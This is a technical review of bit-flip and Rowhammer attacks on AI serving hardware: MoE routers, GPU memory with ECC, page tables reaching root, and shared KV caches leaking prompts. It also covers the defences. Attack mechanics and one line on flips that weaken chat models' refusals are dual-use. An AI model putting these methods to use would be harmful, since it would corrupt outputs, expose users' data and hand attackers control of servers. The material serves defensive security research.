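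If an attacker breaks a model outright, users notice the nonsense and the operator can reload the weights. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, studied a less obvious harm in mixture-of-experts models. A language model ends its answer by producing a special end marker, and they found that some experts are active far more often when the model produces this marker than at other times. The router scores each expert and picks the highest-scoring ones, so bit flips in the router's parameters can lower these experts' scores until it stops choosing them. The model then keeps writing until it hits a length limit, and the customer pays for the extra text if the service charges by the token.

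The attack flipped three bits for each targeted expert, and its effects varied widely between models. In Mixtral, six flips in the router roughly tripled the length of the output on a news-classification test and left accuracy unchanged at 84%, but they had almost no effect on the length of summaries. In GPT-OSS-20B, targeting 25 experts lengthened answers by 177% to 556% across four tests. Classification accuracy fell by one to six points, and the score for summaries fell by two thirds. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, answers on the sentiment test grew by tens of thousands of per cent, and accuracy fell from 92% to 2% or less.

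Percentages of that size mostly come from answers that were originally short. A one-token reply that grows to the experiment's limit of 1,024 tokens has increased by 102,300%. The paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from a test in which the researchers switched experts off by hand. They did all the bit flips in software and did not attempt a physical attack.

Other attacks target particular answers. With fewer than 50 bit flips made in software, *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) caused language models to give chosen false answers to selected questions. It affected answers to other questions much less than earlier attacks had. Bit flips can also make a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests. All these attacks on language models require the attacker to know the weights, which anyone can download if the model is openly published. Of these attacks, only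 CoarseHammer has worked on physical memory.

### Defences for stored weights

**Range restriction** limits the values that pass from one layer to the next, so that a single huge value cannot distort the network's output. It works well in floating point. When Hong and colleagues capped AlexNet's activations at the largest values seen in normal use, the vulnerable share of its parameters fell from 47% to 5% with no loss of accuracy. A tighter, fixed cap lowered that share to 3% but also reduced accuracy from 57% to 40%.

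Abumandour and colleagues added a published range limiter, Ranger, to all six integer CNNs, but CoarseHammer's success rates did not change. The 8-bit format already imposes almost the same limits, and a damaged bias harms the network by holding a channel at the limit. Stricter, separate bounds for each channel lowered the success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs on the other five networks.

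**Multi-exit models** use early exits, originally a way to save hardware resources, as a defence. Aegis adds a classifier to each block of the network and picks an exit at random for each input, so a fault in a late layer affects only some answers. It raised the number of flips that progressive bit search needed by up to 38 times, but raised CoarseHammer's median for ResNet-18 only from four flips to six, and every run still succeeded. Most of the target tensors in that network lie in the first few layers, which feed at least eight of the nine exits. Training the exits on CoarseHammer's flips raised the median to ten, and 99% of runs succeeded.

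**Weight encoding** changes how the model stores its weights, either to limit the damage a bit flip can do or to reveal that one has happened. On the 20-layer ResNet, storing each weight in a single bit raised the average number of flips a progressive search needs from 28 to 541. Other schemes embed an error-correcting code in the 8-bit weights, or protect their top bits, which bit searches nearly always choose. Abumandour and colleagues point out that most such defences leave the biases and normalisation weights unchanged. The designers of one defence had assumed that these tensors were too small for Rowhammer to hit.

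Closing the gap should add little overhead. High-precision tensors make up less than 0.04% of the parameter bits in the four language models, so storing two spare copies of each and taking a majority vote whenever the model reads them would add less than 0.08% to its memory. For the CNNs, the extra memory would range from 0.4% to 19%, since the smallest networks have proportionally more biases. The vote would take some time at every layer, and the copies would have to be in separate parts of memory so that an attacker couldn't damage two of them together.

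**On-chip monitors** check the computation, rather than the weights, for signs of damage. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes accelerator counters that record statistics of each layer's activations, such as how many are zero and how unevenly they are spread. A small classifier on the chip compares these statistics with the normal pattern. If it raises an alarm, the system identifies the layers that deviate most and moves their unusual weights towards typical values.

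The detector was right up to 98% of the time on image models and 74% to 95% of the time on language models. Repair restored nearly all the lost accuracy in image models but only part of it in language models. The overhead, estimated from a chip design in an older 28-nanometre process, was under 3% in energy, under 4% in chip area and about 10% in running time. Unlike the overhead of an error-correcting code, it does not depend on how many bits an attacker flips. A CoarseHammer flip that shifts half the activations in a network should produce a large change for the monitor to detect. Repair is less certain, because the method resets weights and the damage would be in a bias. A detector that is wrong one time in twenty would also raise many false alarms on a busy server, where almost every check is of an undamaged model.

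**Formal verification** aims to prove mathematically that no flip of a specified kind can change a model's answer on a specified set of inputs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues took this approach in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025). Such a proof holds only for the parameters and the number of flips it covers, so a proof about 8-bit weights would not apply to a 32-bit bias. Fine-tuning would also invalidate the proof by changing the weights. Developers can still use verification to identify which parameters need protection before deploying a model.

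The remaining option is to prevent the flips. Newer memory helps less than its makers hoped. Guo and colleagues report in *TFL* that the first successful Rowhammer attack on DDR5 worked on only one of ten modules, but a later attack, Phoenix, produced flips reliably. Keeping different programs' data physically apart is more dependable. ZebRAM does this by placing an unused guard row next to every row of data, and the guard rows can take up to half the memory. Citadel separates whole programs from each other and uses 7.2% of memory on average. According to Abumandour and colleagues, either would stop CoarseHammer, because the attacker's rows would no longer be next to the victim's.

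## Rowhammer on GPU memory and the limits of error correction

CoarseHammer attacked models held in a server's main memory. Most large models run on GPUs, which have separate memory chips. In 2025, GPUHammer, by Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto, showed the first Rowhammer bit flips in a graphics card's own memory. It targeted the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a 48 GB GDDR6 workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

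### Why GPU memory seemed hard to hammer

A Rowhammer attacker needs to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows of the same memory bank. On a CPU, privileged software can look up where data is physically stored, but NVIDIA hides this on its GPUs, even from administrators. The Toronto group worked out the layout by timing memory reads. Two reads take slightly longer if they fall in different rows of one bank, because the memory has to close the first row before opening the second. Mapping a bank this way took about four hours.

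Reads from GPU memory are also slow, taking about 300 nanoseconds compared with about 60 on a CPU, and the A6000 refreshes every row after only 23 milliseconds. A single thread (one sequence of instructions) achieved around 100,000 activations in 32 milliseconds. Divided among 16 rows, that is less than 7,000 each, which is too few to flip bits in most memory. However, a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and spreading the reads over many threads raised the rate to 620,000, close to the memory's physical limit of about 700,000.

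The remaining obstacle was target row refresh. In the A6000 it seems to track 16 rows per bank, since hammering 16 rows or fewer never flipped a bit and hammering more did. The attacker therefore has to use most of the activations on decoy rows. In the most productive tests each row received about 16,400 activations per refresh period. The most sensitive cell needed 12,300 to flip, so only cells with thresholds between those two figures could flip.

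### Eight flips and five image classifiers

Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of the A6000 for 30 hours each and found eight bit flips, at least one in every bank. The same tests on a laptop RTX 3080 and on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory, found none.

There are other published counts for the same attack. *GPUThor*, a later paper by Lin and colleagues from the same group, gives GPUHammer's result as 16 flips per gigabyte. This is the same finding in different units, because eight flips in four banks is two per bank, and a gigabyte contains eight banks of 128 MB. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) prints this as "16-bit flips per gigabyte", but each of the eight flips changed a single bit, in a different row. A third figure, 22, comes from *GPUThor*'s rerun of the old method on four banks of an A6000. The rerun filled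 the memory with four data patterns instead of two, which probably explains part of the increase, because whether a cell flips depends on the bits stored in and around it.

To show that eight flips were enough to do harm, the researchers attacked five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Attacker and victim took turns on the same card, with ECC switched off. Both used a popular memory manager that immediately reassigns freed memory to the next program that requests it, so the attacker could influence where the victim's weights were stored. The researchers tried four of the eight weak cells, all of which flip from 0 to 1. They made 50 attempts per model with each cell, moving the weights each time, and recorded the worst result. The table shows the results for one cell that hit the top exponent bit and one that hit a fraction bit.

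| Model | Accuracy before | After exponent flip | After fraction flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG-16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| Inception-V3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

News reports usually give a fall in accuracy from 80% to under 1%, which is the ResNet-50 result. The five models averaged 71% before the attack and all scored about 0.1% after it, no better than random guessing. An attacker would rarely need all 50 attempts. With the exponent flip in the table, the models had lost on average a fifth of their accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% of it after eight.

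The fraction flips had almost no effect in any of their 50 attempts. The memory manager places data in steps of 256 bytes and a 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so moving the model changes which weight sits on a weak cell but not which bit of that weight. Each weak cell is therefore either always useful against 16-bit models or never useful, and two of the four tested were useful. None of the eight weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, so the attack did little damage to 32-bit models. An 8-bit model would also have been a harder target, except in its high-precision tensors.

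This attack on a commercial card confirmed what Hong and colleagues had simulated in 2019, but it required a shared card, a memory manager the attacker could exploit, and no ECC.

### What error correction costs

NVIDIA confirmed the problem and recommended enabling ECC, which would have corrected all eight bit flips. In a July 2025 security notice quoted by The Hacker News, the company cited the researchers' finding that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre products from seven families, including Volta, Turing, Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell.

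On the A6000, the error-correcting code takes up 6.25% of the card's ordinary 48 GB of memory, according to Lin and colleagues, which leaves 45 GB for programs. Reading and checking the code also uses memory bandwidth. The group measured a bandwidth loss of up to 12% and a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning programs. An operator with a hundred fully loaded cards would need roughly three to eleven more to do the same work.

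That overhead is modest, but users see no benefit from it unless they are attacked. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* predicted that gamers would be reluctant to accept it. Some customers can't turn ECC on at all. When the Toronto group rented three other workstation cards for its next study, ECC was off and the cloud provider didn't let customers change the setting.

### From corrupted data to control of the host

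In April 2026, three research teams published attacks that used GPU bit flips to take over the whole computer. GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach all corrupt page tables, the lists that map the addresses a program uses to locations in physical memory. A program can reach only the memory its page tables point to, which keeps users' data separate. The GPU stores these tables in the same GDDR memory as other data, so Rowhammer can flip their bits too.

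If a bit flip changes the address in a page table entry, the entry points to different memory. The attacker tries to make it point to another page table. The attacker can then write any entries in that table and use them to read and change anything in the GPU's memory, including another user's model. Table entries can also point to the host computer's memory, which gives the attacker a route from the GPU to the CPU side.

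The input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), a standard protection, restricts which parts of host memory a device can access. GDDRHammer and GeForge work only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default BIOS setting, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). *GPUBreach* (2026), which shares several authors with GPUHammer, describes an attack that works with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of the NVIDIA driver's buffers. The attack corrupts the data in those buffers to trigger bugs in the driver, which runs with full privileges, and so gives the attacker a command line with administrator ("root") rights, as The Hacker News (2026) explains. The researchers also used their access to GPU memory to steal cryptographic keys from an NVIDIA software library and to degrade a model's accuracy.

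In the GPUHammer experiment, the attacker damaged another user's data, so the two had to share a GPU. A page-table attack corrupts the attacker's own page tables, so any untrusted program can attempt it, even on a card with a single user. The attacker also no longer has to find a weak memory cell that holds a damaging bit of the model, because a program that can write to all of the GPU's memory can replace the weights or copy them.

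GeForge produced about two bit flips per bank, GPUBreach about six and GDDRHammer 95. These rates were still low enough for ECC to stop all three attacks, so NVIDIA's advice to enable ECC remained sound.

### GPUThor: thousands of flips per bank

The earlier GPU attacks activated every row equally often, so most of the activations went to decoys. Attacks on CPU memory had already shown that hammering the rows next to the victim much harder than the decoys flips far more bits, but this didn't seem to work on a GPU. Lin and colleagues found that this was because the GPU often merges repeated reads of the same row into a single activation, and they found a way to issue reads that it does not merge. The memory's protective refreshes also came much less often than earlier work had assumed, which left more time for undisturbed hammering.

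The resulting attack, GPUThor, delivers up to 110,000 activations per refresh period to the rows that cause the flips. This is 6.6 times as many as GPUHammer, and enough to flip cells that GPUHammer could not. The group tested four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with ECC off, hammering four banks on each for 24 hours per bank. The last column gives the number of pairs of flips in the same 16-byte ECC block.

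| Card | Memory | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per GB | Double flips in a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 |
| RTX A5000 | 24 GB | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 |
| RTX A4500 | 20 GB | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 |
| RTX A4000 | 16 GB | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 |

The A5000 also had two triple flips. Its bit-flip rate per gigabyte approaches the 550,000 that Blacksmith, a leading attack on CPU memory, reached on DDR4.

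The paper's headline claim of up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer needs care, because it divides the new result on the A5000 by the old one on an A6000. The A5000 is more prone to bit flips, and GPUHammer alone found 658 on it. Measured on the same card, the improvement was still very large, at 143-fold on the A5000 and 2,602-fold on the A6000.

With ECC off, GPUThor's extra flips cut the time needed to take over the host by the GPUBreach route on the A6000 from almost 22 hours to 1.1 minutes. With the old hammering method, nearly all of that time was spent searching for a flip in a useful part of a page-table entry.

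### Why more flips defeat the code

ECC fails when several flips fall in one block, and the number of such coincidences rises much faster than the number of flips. If n flips land at random among N blocks, the expected numbers are roughly

double flips ≈ n² / 2N

triple flips ≈ n³ / 6N²

A bank of the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks of 16 bytes. GPUHammer found two flips per bank, and if flips land at random, the chance that both fall in one block is about one in eight million. GPUThor found an average of 14,311 flips per bank, which would produce about 12 double flips by chance, and it reported 13. For the A5000, the same calculation gives 66, against a measured average of 77. Chance accounts for most of the double flips, so the attacker doesn't need to aim at a particular block. A hundred times as many flips produces ten thousand times as many double flips and a million times as many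 triple flips.

A double flip and a triple flip have very different effects, and a small textbook code shows why. It protects four data bits, A to D, with four check bits. Each check bit records whether the number of 1s among three of the data bits is odd or even. On every read the memory repeats the four checks and notes which ones no longer agree, writing 1 for a mismatch:

- a flip in A gives 0111, B gives 1011, C gives 1101 and D gives 1110
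- a flip in one of the check bits gives 1000, 0100, 0010 or 0001

Each single-bit flip produces its own pattern of mismatched checks, which identifies the bit to repair. If several bits flip, their patterns combine, and two mismatches in the same check cancel out.

| Bits that flip | Resulting pattern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0111 | Repairs A, correctly |
| A and B | 1100 | Reports an error it cannot repair |
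| A, B and C | 0001 | "Repairs" a healthy check bit and reports success |

Every single-flip pattern contains an odd number of 1s. Two of these patterns always combine into one with an even number of 1s, which can't be mistaken for a single flip. Three combine into one with an odd number, which can match the pattern for a single flip of a different bit. The memory then changes that fourth bit, which was correct, and returns the corrupted data as valid, an error engineers call silent data corruption.

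NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code its cards use. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues observed the textbook result of a triple flip. The card counted the three flips as one corrected error, flipped a fourth bit whose position depended on the other three, and let the program continue.

### The attack with ECC switched on

The researchers could enable ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They hammered four of its banks again and recorded 94 detected errors that the card could not repair and one silent error. That is 23.5 detected errors per bank in a day of hammering, or about one an hour. In August, the press reported 11 detected errors and one silent error in a day on one bank, but those figures come from an earlier stage of the work. The rate of detected errors in the final paper is about twice as high, while silent errors remain rare, with only one reported in each version.

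On these cards, even a detected error ends every program running on the GPU and leaves the card unusable until someone resets it. The paper cites an average repair time of 0.3 hours for a GPU server in the cloud. At 23.5 errors for every 24 hours of hammering, the server would be down 22.7% of the time, or about five and a half hours a day. At each crash, a language-model service on that server would lose whatever its users were doing.

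The card also replaces a damaged row with one of the bank's eight spares after each detected error. After the ninth error in a bank, the card marks itself as defective, which entitles the owner to a replacement from NVIDIA. The test card reached that point within 18 hours. A dishonest owner could use this to exchange an old card for a new one.

Lin and colleagues then took over the host with ECC on, in two ways. The first used the silent error. Because the card did not detect this error, they could corrupt a page table and continue as in GPUBreach, and obtained root access even with the IOMMU enabled. The second used detected errors, and 26 of the 94 fell in a suitable part of a page-table entry. After detecting an error, the card lets running programs continue for about 10 milliseconds before stopping them, and they can use the corrupted table during that time. The researchers' program needed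 less than one millisecond to give itself root access, which it kept after the GPU crashed. This second method works only with the IOMMU off.

Finding suitable bit flips took about four days, because the search had to avoid triggering the errors it was looking for. The attack then gained control of memory in less than two minutes. Hammering memory for four days unnoticed would be harder on a shared server than on a machine the attacker has rented alone. The demonstration assumed that the card had a single user.

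The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gives root access on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the GPUThor paper supports that only for the A6000. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack, because it had six times as many double flips and the only triple flips in the tests with ECC off. The researchers estimate that it would have a detected error every 20 minutes.

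The experiments with ECC on didn't target a neural network. An attacker who wanted to damage weights directly would need at least three flips in a block that contained an important weight. Four days of hammering produced only one silent error, so the attacker would have little choice of which block to corrupt. Taking over the host is a more practical way to tamper with the model. Once the attacker has root access, ECC offers no protection, because the attacker can write new weights in the normal way and the memory will compute a valid code for them.

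### NVIDIA's revised advice

NVIDIA published a new security notice in August 2026, which OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, summarised for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now says it should not count as a complete mitigation. It also advises operators to switch on the IOMMU and check that it isolates devices, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a card. For work that needs more assurance, NVIDIA recommends its data-centre products. A driver update can't fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

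According to the OSG summary, NVIDIA considers that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. "Limit" is the safer word, because the silent-error attack reached root with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU did stop the version that uses detected errors. These are almost a hundred times as common as silent errors, so the IOMMU still makes the attack much harder.

Monitoring corrected errors takes little effort and should catch most attempts. An attacker who hammers for days causes many single-bit flips, which ECC corrects and counts. A sudden rise in that count is a strong warning on a card that normally reports almost no errors. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops. Silent errors also don't trigger row replacement, so an operator who watches only for replaced rows would miss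 them.

Isolation works well against some of these attacks. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU and its confidential-computing mode, which reserves whole GPUs for one customer, prevent the original GPUHammer attack on a neighbour's weights because they never place the attacker's rows next to the victim's. Neither was designed to stop a program from hammering its own page tables, and the researchers left these settings for later work.

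A lasting fix would require changes to the memory itself. Lin and colleagues suggest per-row activation counting or a stronger code like Chipkill, which IBM developed for servers. Both would add to the overhead that some users already avoid.

### High-bandwidth memory and newer cards

Large models in data centres mostly run on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so how much these attacks matter for AI depends heavily on whether HBM is vulnerable. GPUHammer caused no bit flips on an A100 with HBM2e, and GPUThor caused none on an A30 with HBM2. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the A100 test covered four banks with the older, weaker method and the A30 test covered one gigabyte.

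Rowhammer can flip bits in HBM too. Researchers who connected HBM2 chips directly to a test board flipped bits after about 20,000 activations, not many more than the 12,300 needed on the A6000. The HBM on GPUs may have a better refresh circuit that current attacks don't bypass. Some of it also has error correction inside the memory chip, which would hide single flips from both researchers and users.

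GPUThor also failed on every newer card tested, including the L4, the L40 and the RTX 4090. Two cards of the vulnerable Ampere generation, the A10 and a laptop RTX 3080, showed no flips either, although both have GDDR6. OSG had warned its members about the A10 because of its memory type, while noting that NVIDIA had not confirmed it as vulnerable. Memory type is evidently a poorer guide to vulnerability than differences between chips, and customers seldom know who made the chips on a card. GPU memory is soldered in place, so researchers can't swap modules as they do with CPU memory and need another expensive card to test different chips.

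The newest products, such as the H100 with HBM3 and the RTX 5090 with GDDR7, have error correction inside the memory chips. The Toronto group reported no flips on them. On-chip correction raises the number of flips an attacker needs, as ECC did on the A6000, but attackers have already defeated it in DDR5. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine a detected error to the program that caused it, so one user's hammering should no longer crash other users' work. But their error-correcting codes are no stronger than the A6000's, so a triple flip would get through them too.

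The A6000 shows why a failed Rowhammer attack is weak evidence that a card is safe. In 2025, researchers found eight weak cells in four of its memory banks. A year later, the same group found more than 57,000 in four banks of the same model of card, because they had learned to hammer the memory more effectively.

### Altering weights without Rowhammer

An attacker who already has privileged access to part of the server doesn't need to disturb memory cells. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated this by altering a model's weights through compromised infrastructure. Such an attacker can choose which weights to change, regardless of which memory cells are weak.

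ECC, row counters and separate memory channels deal with bits that change without being written to, but they have no effect on a deliberate write by privileged software. Checking the weights in memory against a trusted checksum would reveal both kinds of change, provided the attacker can't also tamper with the program that does the check.

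## Faults in the shared cache and compiled code of language-model servers

A checksum of a language model's weights does not detect bit flips in the server's key-value cache, in the table that records where each piece of the cache is, or in the machine code that runs the model. A flip in any of these can produce wrong answers, and some flips reveal one user's text to another or slow the server a hundredfold.

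### How a server shares its cache

A server handles many requests at once and can't know in advance how long each reply will be. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, therefore divides the cache into blocks, normally of 16 tokens each, and assigns more blocks to a request as its reply grows. Each request has a row in a block table, which lists its block numbers in order.

Many requests begin with the same text, usually a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). vLLM computes the blocks for this text once and enters them in the row of every request that starts with it. To find reusable blocks, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) from each block's tokens and the previous block's hash. A block therefore matches only if all the text before it matches too.

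Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, used a system prompt of about 103 tokens. It fills six blocks, and the last few tokens go into a seventh together with the start of the user's question, so users can't reliably share that one. In a simplified version with three users, the block table might look like this:

| User | Application | Blocks for the system prompt | Block for the question |
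|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Help desk | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 8 |
| Bob | Help desk | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 9 |
| Carol | Translation | 10, 11 | 12 |

In Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, a block takes up about 2.25 MiB. If a thousand people use the help desk at once, sharing six blocks saves about 13 GiB of memory and almost all the work of processing the system prompt.

However, a flipped bit in block 3 affects Alice, Bob and everyone else who uses the help desk, though not Carol. A checksum of the weights would not detect it. vLLM never rewrites a full block and removes the least recently used blocks first, so a corrupted block stays in memory for as long as people keep using the help desk.

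### One flip in a shared block

Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped the bits in software. They targeted the cached values rather than the keys because an error in a value goes straight into a layer's output, whereas an error in a key first passes through a step that spreads it out. The cache used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The table shows how four different flips change a stored 0.5, and the percentage of responses that changed when the researchers flipped each of those bits in a random value. Each percentage is an average over 150 trials, with 2 to 32 simultaneous requests.

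| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes | Responses that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 | 19.8% |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 42.7% |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 45.9% |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 91.9% |

In tests where the model always chose the most likely next token, changing one stored number by less than 1% altered a fifth of the responses. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such a small change can reverse their ranking, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

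In 176 of the 2,400 trials, the output became repetitive nonsense. All but one of these cases came from faults in the top three exponent bits. With that one exception, the text stayed fluent when the fault was at any of the other 13 positions. In one response, a list of example atoms changed from "Hydrogen" and "Helium" to "Hydrogen" and "Oxygen".

The damage affected only requests that read the corrupted block. In 120 trials with two groups of users, the group with a different system prompt received exactly the same responses as before. The corruption also persisted. In 240 runs on Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers sent 100 requests after each flip, and responses to later requests were about as likely to change as responses to earlier ones. The corrupted block was still in the cache at the end of every run.

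### From changed answers to wrong ones

Counting changed responses overstates the harm, because a changed response can still be correct. Oxygen and helium, for instance, are equally good examples of an atom. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026), a follow-up published in November, measured how often a flip turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The flips were again simulated on Qwen3-8B, this time at 30 random places in the shared blocks. These are the results for the highest fraction bit, and those for the sign bit were almost the same.

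| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

A model can write a program or an argument in many ways and still reach the right result, but a trivia answer is only a few words long, so most changes affect the answer itself. The trivia figure is somewhat too high because the automatic scoring rejected some acceptable wordings, such as "Tamar River" for "Tamar". When the researchers read the changes themselves, they judged 47% of them harmful.

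The harm fell almost entirely on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong even without a fault. To identify these, the researchers had the fault-free model answer each question 16 times with random sampling. In the trivia set, the model gave at least one wrong answer to 11% of the questions, and all the harm fell on those. If someone can score the answers, an operator can therefore estimate the damage from a flip without injecting any faults.

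These errors are hard to distinguish from normal variation. A server groups requests into batches, and a different grouping slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. Regrouping alone changed 11% of the programming answers, nearly as many as a bit flip did. It also made 1.5% of the reasoning answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a bit flip.

A fourth task tested whether the model still followed a system prompt that forbade medical advice. With 11 of the 30 flips in the fraction bit, the model refused as instructed but then made a medical claim, for instance that a stiff neck might come from the pillow. This happened on only two of the test requests.

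The total damage depends on how many requests read the corrupted block before it leaves the cache. An average flip would cause about 380 wrong answers over 10,000 reasoning questions that the model would otherwise answer correctly, and about 31 over the same number of trivia questions. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite logs from a large provider in which 99% of cached blocks were last reused within 97 seconds, but blocks holding system prompts were reused for up to 20 hours.

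Nobody has yet carried out this attack on physical memory. Researchers have shown separately that an attacker can find out whether a prompt is in the cache and can flip suitable bits in GPU memory. The missing step is getting a long-lived shared block onto a weak memory cell. Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem to vLLM's maintainers in April and offered a patch, which the maintainers declined because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

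### BlockJack: reading someone else's block

An attacker can also corrupt the table and leave the blocks intact. In the example above, Alice's question is in block 8 and Bob's is in block 9, or 1000 and 1001 in binary. If the last bit of Alice's entry flips from 0 to 1, the server reads Bob's question instead of Alice's and bases Alice's reply on it. If the last bit of Bob's entry flips from 1 to 0, Bob gets a reply based on Alice's question. Both 8 and 9 are valid block numbers, so the server reports no error.

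*BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions, first by simulating the faults in vLLM on seven models with one to nine billion parameters. In its main example of a leak, the victim asks how to treat stage 2 lung cancer and the attacker asks about flu. After one table entry changes, the attacker receives advice on surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. Corrupting a single entry exposed the victim's text on all seven models.

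One study of misleading replies used 248 scenarios based on real patients' messages. The victim describes a possible emergency, such as crushing chest pain with a numb arm, while the attacker describes mild chest pain after a heavy meal. In 5.2% to 41.1% of scenarios, depending on the model and the judge, the reply to the victim recommended less urgent care than before the attack but still seemed to fit the question.

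The range is wide partly because ratings differed among the five language models that judged the replies. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rate was 5.2% according to one judge and 31.9% according to another. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable. When the attacker asked about an unrelated complaint, urgency fell about as often, but the share of replies that seemed to fit the victim's question dropped by 11 to 19 percentage points. The attack is therefore harder to notice on a specialised service, where users ask about similar things.

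Wang and colleagues then attacked physical memory with Rowhammer. They ran vLLM's CPU version with Llama-3.2-1B on a desktop computer with DDR4 memory, and made 20 attempts of up to 90 minutes each. Three of the ten attempts to read the victim's text succeeded, and so did eight of the ten attempts to alter the victim's reply. Each successful bit flip took about 15 seconds of hammering.

The researchers had two advantages that an ordinary attacker would lack. They used a privileged kernel module to place the block table on a weak memory cell, since their unprivileged method had worked in only 36 of 302 tries. They also paused the server during hammering, because otherwise the server and the hammering program competed for memory access. On GPU servers, recent versions of vLLM keep the block table in GPU memory for most models, and the study didn't attempt the attack there.

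The attacker also has difficulty choosing the victim. A newly started server assigns block numbers in ascending order, so an attacker can predict them. Once every block has been used, the order depends on other users' activity. A bit flip might then expose a random user's text or have no useful effect.

### Protecting the cache, and what it costs

Yamamoto and Matsuura propose a checksum to detect flipped bits inside a block. The server hashes a block's contents when it stores the block, and again each time a new request reuses it. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it. The method took about 100 lines of new code and caught all 120 flips in a test, with no false alarms. A flip just after a check can still affect one batch of requests.

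Speed was 13.80 tokens per second with the checksum and 13.69 without it, so any slowdown was too small to measure. However, the test ran one request at a time on a workstation whose CPU and GPU share memory. On a server with a separate GPU, the CPU would have to fetch each block over the PCIe bus to check it. For the six-block system prompt, that is 13.5 MiB per request, or about 1.4 GB per second at 100 requests per second. Computing the hash on the GPU would avoid most of this traffic.

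A block checksum doesn't stop BlockJack, because the redirected request reads an intact block. vLLM's maintainers confirmed BlockJack as a vulnerability in September 2026. They and the developers of Sonar, a related serving program, wrote patches that keep a second record of each request's blocks and compare it with the table before every use. Both patches rejected all the corrupted entries that Wang and colleagues tried. The comparison adds a step to every pass through the model, but it checks only a short list of numbers and should take far less computation than hashing megabytes of data. It doesn't detect changes inside a block, so a server needs block checksums as well.

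The most thorough defence against BlockJack gives each customer a separate copy of the serving program with its own blocks. A corrupted table entry then can't point to another customer's data. But each copy needs its own set of weights, about 16 GB for an eight-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format, and the operator can no longer batch different customers' requests together.

vLLM also has a cheaper option called a cache salt, a value that goes into the hash so that only users with the same salt share blocks. This limits how many people a corrupted block affects. It doesn't stop BlockJack, because all the blocks remain in one pool and the table can still point to any of them.

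vLLM's developers introduced the salt to deal with a different problem, which is that shared caches leak prompts through response times. If the server already has the blocks for a prompt, the first token of the reply arrives sooner. An attacker can therefore send a guess and infer from a fast reply that another user recently sent text with the same beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They sent long random prompts from one account, then sent prompts with the same beginning from another, and compared the response times with those for new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, including OpenAI, different customers shared a cache on at least one model. After the researchers reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer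 sharing caches between organisations.

An attacker needs many guesses to recover an unknown prompt. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), an earlier attack recovered whole prompts by guessing one token at a time, but it fails on current vLLM, where the attacker must guess all 16 tokens of a block correctly before seeing any effect. Prompts built from a known template are still at risk because the attacker only has to guess the part that varies.

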